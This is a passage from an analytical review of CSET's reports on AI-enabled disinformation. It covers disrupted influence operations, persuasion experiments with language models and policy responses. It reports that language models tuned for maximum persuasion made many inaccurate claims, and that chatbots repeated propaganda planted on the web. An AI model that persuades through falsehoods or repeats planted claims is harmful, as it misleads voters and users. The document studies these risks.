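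In October OpenAI reported an Iranian and a Russian operation, both rated higher than most of its earlier cases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, gives the ratings as Category Four and Category Five respectively. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian one, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", was the first Category Five operation the company had disrupted. It used a fake research centre, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The centre recruited local people who did research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence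 ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

That rating, the highest of any operation, is weak evidence that AI had made propaganda effective, because AI wrote relatively little of what the public read. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. Part of the evidence for the operation's success also comes from those internal reports, whose writers had good reason to exaggerate. OpenAI had earlier given a Four to a China-origin operation that planted articles in Latin American newspapers and websites, possibly by paying for them. The two operations seem to have gained more reach through unwitting employees, editors and radio transmitters than through better text.

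Actualization remains unproven. The nearest thing to a visible effect is DC Weekly's false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. Nobody has shown how many people it persuaded. Even in this case, according to Wack and colleagues, AI rewrote the site's routine articles, which probably made the invented stories alongside them look like news.

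### Experiments on persuasion and tailoring

Experiments can show whether a message persuades better because a machine has fitted it to its reader, which case reports can't. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

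The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with such details and with facts such as age and party, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. Together these added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. Other changes mattered far more:

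| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

That result counts against one of CSET's central assumptions, that precise tailoring would give AI much of its power, but gives some support to another, that bots able to converse would matter. The experiment didn't test all of the tailoring forecast. It assigned people an issue and adapted the argument to them, whereas a propagandist can also choose whom to approach and about what. Finding a few thousand people already angry about a mosque may help a propagandist more than any rewording.

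Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The researchers also had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn. A version of GPT-4o trained to predict changes of opinion then picked the reply it expected to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model, so the model that writes the replies needn't be the best available. The settings that persuaded most also tended to produce more false claims. In a combination chosen for maximum persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and about 30% of the model's claims were inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to cause the greater persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive.

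In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI out-persuaded ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. It also influenced people's actions, raising more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and messages of about 50 words, it no longer had an advantage over coached debaters.

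These results help explain how the Telegram bots performed, since a stray comment under a video is very different from a nine-minute exchange full of facts. The main obstacle to using such long exchanges, according to the 2025 study, is that people outside a paid survey may not want to discuss politics with a machine for that long. Anyone who finds a way to keep them talking has a stronger tool than CSET could have known about in 2021.

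### What the forecasts underweighted

CSET's summary of Part 2 warns about openly released research and about firms that sell influence using content generators. It calls for labeling chatbots so that people know when they are talking to one, but it does not discuss propagandists using cheap consumer chatbots for their own writing and office work. Yet one person in rural Bangladesh, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024. In the Central African Republic, the operator had Claude draft staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia and score employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. RICHDATA has no stage for personnel management or for reports to head office, though such reports were the main use of AI in the Dark Clark case.

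The summary also did not foresee that AI companies would help detect campaigns. CSET wrote that online platforms "are in the best position to discover and report on known campaigns", and gave AI researchers the job of testing their systems and being careful about what they published. But AI companies can see an operation while its staff are still planning it, because the staff type the plans into the product. OpenAI discovered IBI in this way, when an inquiry into some AI-generated posts led it to the institute behind them.

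Propaganda written for machines to read is a newer problem. Chatbots draw on web pages in training and when they search for an answer, so an operator can publish articles that hardly anyone visits and hope that a chatbot repeats them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy list the poisoning of language models among the long-term consequences of mass-produced propaganda, but do not measure it. If the tactic works, low engagement will be a poor measure of harm. CSET's summary focuses on social media and people's news feeds, so it offers little help with this problem.

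### The operations nobody counts

All the verdicts above are based on detected operations. Investigators find careless operators more easily, such as those who publish their prompts by mistake, so the known cases probably make AI propaganda look clumsier than it is. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so the low ratings of those operations are weak evidence of what they would have achieved.

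Each company also sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic can't follow an operation once the content leaves Claude, so it relies on platforms and outside researchers to learn what happens next. It has no records of operators who run open models. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen people behind surveillance projects move to open models when its safeguards hindered them. Propagandists can do the same. AI companies also investigate only operations that use AI, so their reports can't be used to estimate what share of all propaganda involves it. They also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel rather than as typical.

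OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings are not quite comparable. OpenAI describes Category Three as involving some sign of breakout to authentic audiences. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. It said it had found no evidence of an audience beyond them, so the operation would be a Two under OpenAI's description.

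## The recommendations, their fate and the reports' reception

CSET's hopeful forecast, that AI-powered campaigns need not be very disruptive, depended on societies acting quickly. Part 2 makes nine recommendations. Most fit one of the RICHDATA stages, though CSET doesn't assign them to stages itself. The first recommendation covers user data, synthetic media and chatbots, and each has a separate row below.

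| Stage | Recommendation | How it was meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Keep user data from hostile operators and their proxies | Operators would know less about whom to target |
| Infrastructure | Have Congress examine firms that sell influence, and discourage candidates from using their tools | The firms would lose customers |
| Content | Set shared standards for detecting synthetic media and recording its origin | Platforms and readers could tell what a machine had made |
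| Content | Agree on norms for publishing risky AI research | Operators would find fewer ready-made tools |
| Deployment | Link governments, industry and allied democracies in an early warning system | Defenders would spot new techniques in time to respond |
| Amplification | Share threat information between platforms | An operation removed from one platform would find it harder to continue on another |
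| Amplification | Give newsrooms procedures for covering disinformation | Journalists would not spread a false story by reporting on it |
| Amplification | Open recommendation systems to vetted researchers and counter information bubbles | Outsiders could see how operators exploit the ranking |
| Trolling | Label chatbots | People would know they were arguing with a machine |
| Actualization | Teach schoolchildren and adults about the techniques | Targets would recognise them |
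| All | Use threat modelling and red-teaming | Designers would find weaknesses before release |

In threat modelling, designers work out who might abuse a product and how. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. Both are routine in computer security.

### How well such measures work

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), Bateman and Jackson rated ten common countermeasures, several of them on CSET's list. They found none that was at once well studied, highly effective and easy to scale.

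Limits on data would partly achieve what CSET wanted. Privacy protections measurably weaken targeted political messages, but those messages are only modestly effective even without such protections. The limits also raise costs for small businesses, activists and minority groups that depend on targeted advertising.

Scrutiny of influence firms may be more likely to work than most attempts at deterrence. Bateman and Jackson found little evidence that sanctions, indictments or cyber operations had achieved strategic deterrence, but thought some contract firms might be partly deterrable. Congress has less power over foreign firms with foreign customers, such as the Istanbul company linked to the Malaysian voter-targeting system.

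Most research on labels concerns false or untrustworthy posts rather than chatbots. Large, assertive warnings make people less likely to believe and share a post, while cautious, generic ones often fail. Labels can also make people trust unlabelled content too much. This could be a serious problem with chatbots, because covert operators won't label theirs, and people used to labels may mistake an unlabelled chatbot for a person.

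Bateman and Jackson found strong evidence that the ranking algorithms in recommender systems intensify divisions that begin elsewhere. But independent researchers have not directly studied whether reforming these algorithms would help, and platforms earn their money from the engagement that reform might reduce.

CSET describes discerning humans as "the ultimate line of defense". According to Bateman and Jackson, media literacy training helps people identify false stories and unreliable sources, though reaching large numbers takes money and many years. But CSET wanted people to be able to recognise machine-made disinformation in particular, and that may be the wrong skill to teach. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, participants who knew more about fake news were somewhat more suspicious that a machine had written a text (a correlation of 0.20) but barely more accurate (below 0.12).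 Taking longer seemed to help more. Participants correctly judged whether a text was real or fake 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they were faster, though those who took longer may also have been more careful.

### Early warning in Washington

The US government built part of an early warning system and then dismantled much of it. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened in 2022 as the intelligence agencies' hub for tracking foreign campaigns, regularly published notices about them before the 2024 election. One concerned a viral Russian video that purported to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, the centre's openness helped both parties debunk the video quickly.

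The State Department's own unit began as an office for countering terrorist messaging, turned to foreign state propaganda in 2016 as the Global Engagement Center, and was reorganised under a new name in December 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US shuts down office combating Russian disinformation, Rubio says*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced its closure on 16 April 2025. The administration also shut related units at the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. On 20 August Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, announced that other intelligence offices would absorb the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work. Her office, ODNI, called the centre redundant in a fact sheet and estimated the saving at $7 million a year or more. By law the centre cannot formally close until 2028.

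The centre's reduction also drew criticism from outside the Democratic Party. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, called it "ill-advised" in *5 Recent Instances of Foreign Malign Influence Threatening U.S. National Security* (2025).

Just Security concluded that the United States had effectively ended any meaningful government role, which goes too far. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that two intelligence officials shared the job of coordinating work on election threats ahead of the 2026 midterms, and that ODNI said it would keep the existing procedure for notifications of foreign interference. Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) indicates that the State Department also still does some analysis of foreign propaganda, though the department's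 stated strategy is to promote free expression.

Getting warnings to the people who need them is now harder. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps local officials protect elections, lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce, and cut back its election training. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked how a warning would now reach local election officials. DiMolfetta reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (October 2026) that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners, which CSET had wanted to expand, was weakening.

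### The free-speech objection

Rubio accused the State Department's office of both censorship and waste. In *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the office's predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech". The case against such offices is better than this rhetoric suggests.

CSET's recommendations ask government and industry to share more information and Congress to remove obstacles to sharing. This would give officials more opportunity to tell social media companies that a post looks like foreign propaganda. Even if the official doesn't order its removal, a company may delete the post to be safe because it knows the government has power over it. The person who wrote the post gets no hearing and may never learn that an official was involved.

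It is also hard to limit such a system to foreigners. CSET warned that the line between foreign and domestic operations was blurring, and many Americans sincerely hold opinions that Russian accounts also promote. The State Department's office occasionally named domestic websites and accounts that it believed were amplifying propaganda, according to FOX 29's *State Department shuts down disinformation office targeting Russia, China, Iran*. Officials can also be wrong about what is false, and in an election their superiors have a stake in what they decide. More convincing fake personas make mistakes more likely because they are harder to tell from real people.

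As an example, ODNI wrote in the fact sheet that shortly before Twitter removed the New York Post's October 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop, the centre's predecessor had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses.

Just Security replies that the centre never recommended censoring particular sources or told citizens what to believe. The centre published warnings, and it went to great lengths to explain that Iran wanted to undermine Trump's candidacy, which is hard to reconcile with a plot against him. ODNI's own example is also weaker than it appears, because ODNI alleges coordination but does not claim that officials asked Twitter to remove the story. It concludes only that the relationship "may have been used" against Americans.

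Bateman and Jackson consider the removal of fake accounts more or less politically neutral, but think people can reasonably dispute the authority of any institution that declares what is true and backs this with power. The 2022 essay that CSET reposted likewise advises Congress to prefer content-neutral laws, such as labels for bots and stronger privacy rules, because regulating algorithms directly could raise constitutional problems.

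The objection is therefore strongest against private contacts between officials and platforms and weakest against published warnings. It is a better argument for making officials disclose those contacts than for closing the offices that study foreign campaigns. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs suing over such contacts lacked standing, so it did not rule on whether officials had gone too far.

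### European law and voluntary reporting

The European Union has turned parts of CSET's list into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to ensure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing generators more time to add the marks. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. This access closely matches what CSET wanted for recommendation systems. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

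A propagandist who runs an open model can leave out the watermark. Provenance standards instead let honest publishers show where their material came from. C2PA, an industry standard that Loth and colleagues recommend, defines a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Readers gain little unless publishers attach the record and platforms preserve it.

Information-sharing between American companies is largely voluntary. It can work well, as when OpenAI's tip led Meta to accounts behind the International Burke Institute. But the companies decide what to disclose, and Tisler (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that their threat reports offer "a glimpse". In October 2026 senior Democrats in Congress pressed social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’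 ahead of midterms*.

### Publication norms once open models exist

CSET asked AI researchers to assume that propagandists would misuse whatever they released. A norm of restraint could have been effective in 2021, when few organisations could build a model like GPT-3. It is much less effective now that capable models are free to download, and no publication rule can withdraw the open models that networks such as CopyCop already run. In Loth and colleagues' experiment, participants rated texts on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Text from small open models averaged 0.52 to 0.55, so it was only a little easier to recognise than text from GPT-4o, a leading commercial model, which averaged 0.50.

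A norm could still cover specialised tools, such as the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to pick the most persuasive reply. Researchers can report what such a tool does without releasing it. Current practice is uneven. Loth and colleagues restrict access to their collection of real and generated news and require a data use agreement, yet they publish the source code of the tool that generates such texts. Secrecy also hinders people who build detectors, since they need examples to work with. At best, restraint would delay propagandists, which would help only if defenders used the extra time.

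### Who took the reports up

Practitioners welcomed the reports. OODA Loop's *CSET Introduces a “Disinformation Kill Chain”* ranked CSET among a handful of leading institutions on the subject, but placed Part 1 in a "naming and framing" phase of research and warned readers not to expect a simple solution. On Part 2, OODA Loop praised the "go big or go home" tone of the recommendations. It singled out threat modelling and red-teaming, which it also described as its own core competencies, so its praise was partly self-interested. The Information Professionals Association summarised both parts without criticism.

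It also advertised CSET's online event of 16 February 2022, at which Sedova discussed the work with John Bansemer, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed the CyberAI Project. Sedova told The Grid that researchers needed better ways to measure the influence of campaigns and changes in a society's view of an issue, according to the Information Professionals Association's *Feb 16 Event*. RICHDATA's last stage lacks these measurements. Sedova later coordinated work against Russian information manipulation at the State Department and served at the embassy in Kyiv, according to the Atlantic Council's *Katerina Sedova*.

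Other writers have cited the reports more than they have used the RICHDATA framework. The 2022 essay draws on CSET's account of how operators plant tailored content and hijack online forums, and it repeats several of the recommendations, including a framework for publishing risky research. Loth and colleagues cite RICHDATA but organise their results under five stages of their own. No outside team appears to have published a set of real operations coded using RICHDATA.

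DISARM has had much wider uptake than RICHDATA. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* compares five frameworks, but not RICHDATA, and chooses DISARM to record more than 100 real incidents. Recording incidents usually requires experts and a lot of time, even with DISARM's codes. RICHDATA has no such codes, so its limited uptake as a research tool is unsurprising.

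The two reports have drawn little direct criticism. Nimmo and Hutchins's objections concern kill chains in general, and the most relevant challenge to Part 2 is an argument about the whole subject of AI and disinformation.

### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made that argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They note that false material was never scarce. Most people see little of it, and a small, already receptive minority consumes most of it, so producing more will have little effect unless demand also grows. Better quality adds little because crude fakes already satisfy that minority, and propagandists could make convincing ones with older tools. There is also little evidence that personalised messages persuade much better than ordinary ones.

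Bateman and Jackson also thought that generative AI "might not be a game changer". They note that realism is often not the main reason people believe something, and that repetition, perceived authority or loyalty to a group can matter more. Later events have given this scepticism some support. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the 2024 US presidential election was "supposed to be" the first AI election, and it gives a similar warning about the 2026 midterms.

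One counterargument is that small effects can decide small elections. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told The Record that he worried less about presidential elections than about single states or congressional districts, where he believed foreign actors could have significant influence. That is plausible, but he gave no example.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide a better reply to the sceptics. They support the sceptics on personalisation, but they also found conversations more persuasive, and the sceptics were arguing mainly about content that people read or watch. The sceptics' point about demand still applies, because a propagandist must first get people to talk to the chatbot.

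That obstacle disappears when people are already asking a chatbot for information. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from the video, which was linked to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Its author, Jessica Brandt, is a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. A voter who asks such a tool about a candidate need not be looking for propaganda, and may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. If perceived authority matters as much as Bateman and Jackson suggest, chatbots repeating false claims are a more serious risk than a larger supply of fake articles. But this is a single episode, and it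 doesn't show that the repeated claims convinced voters.
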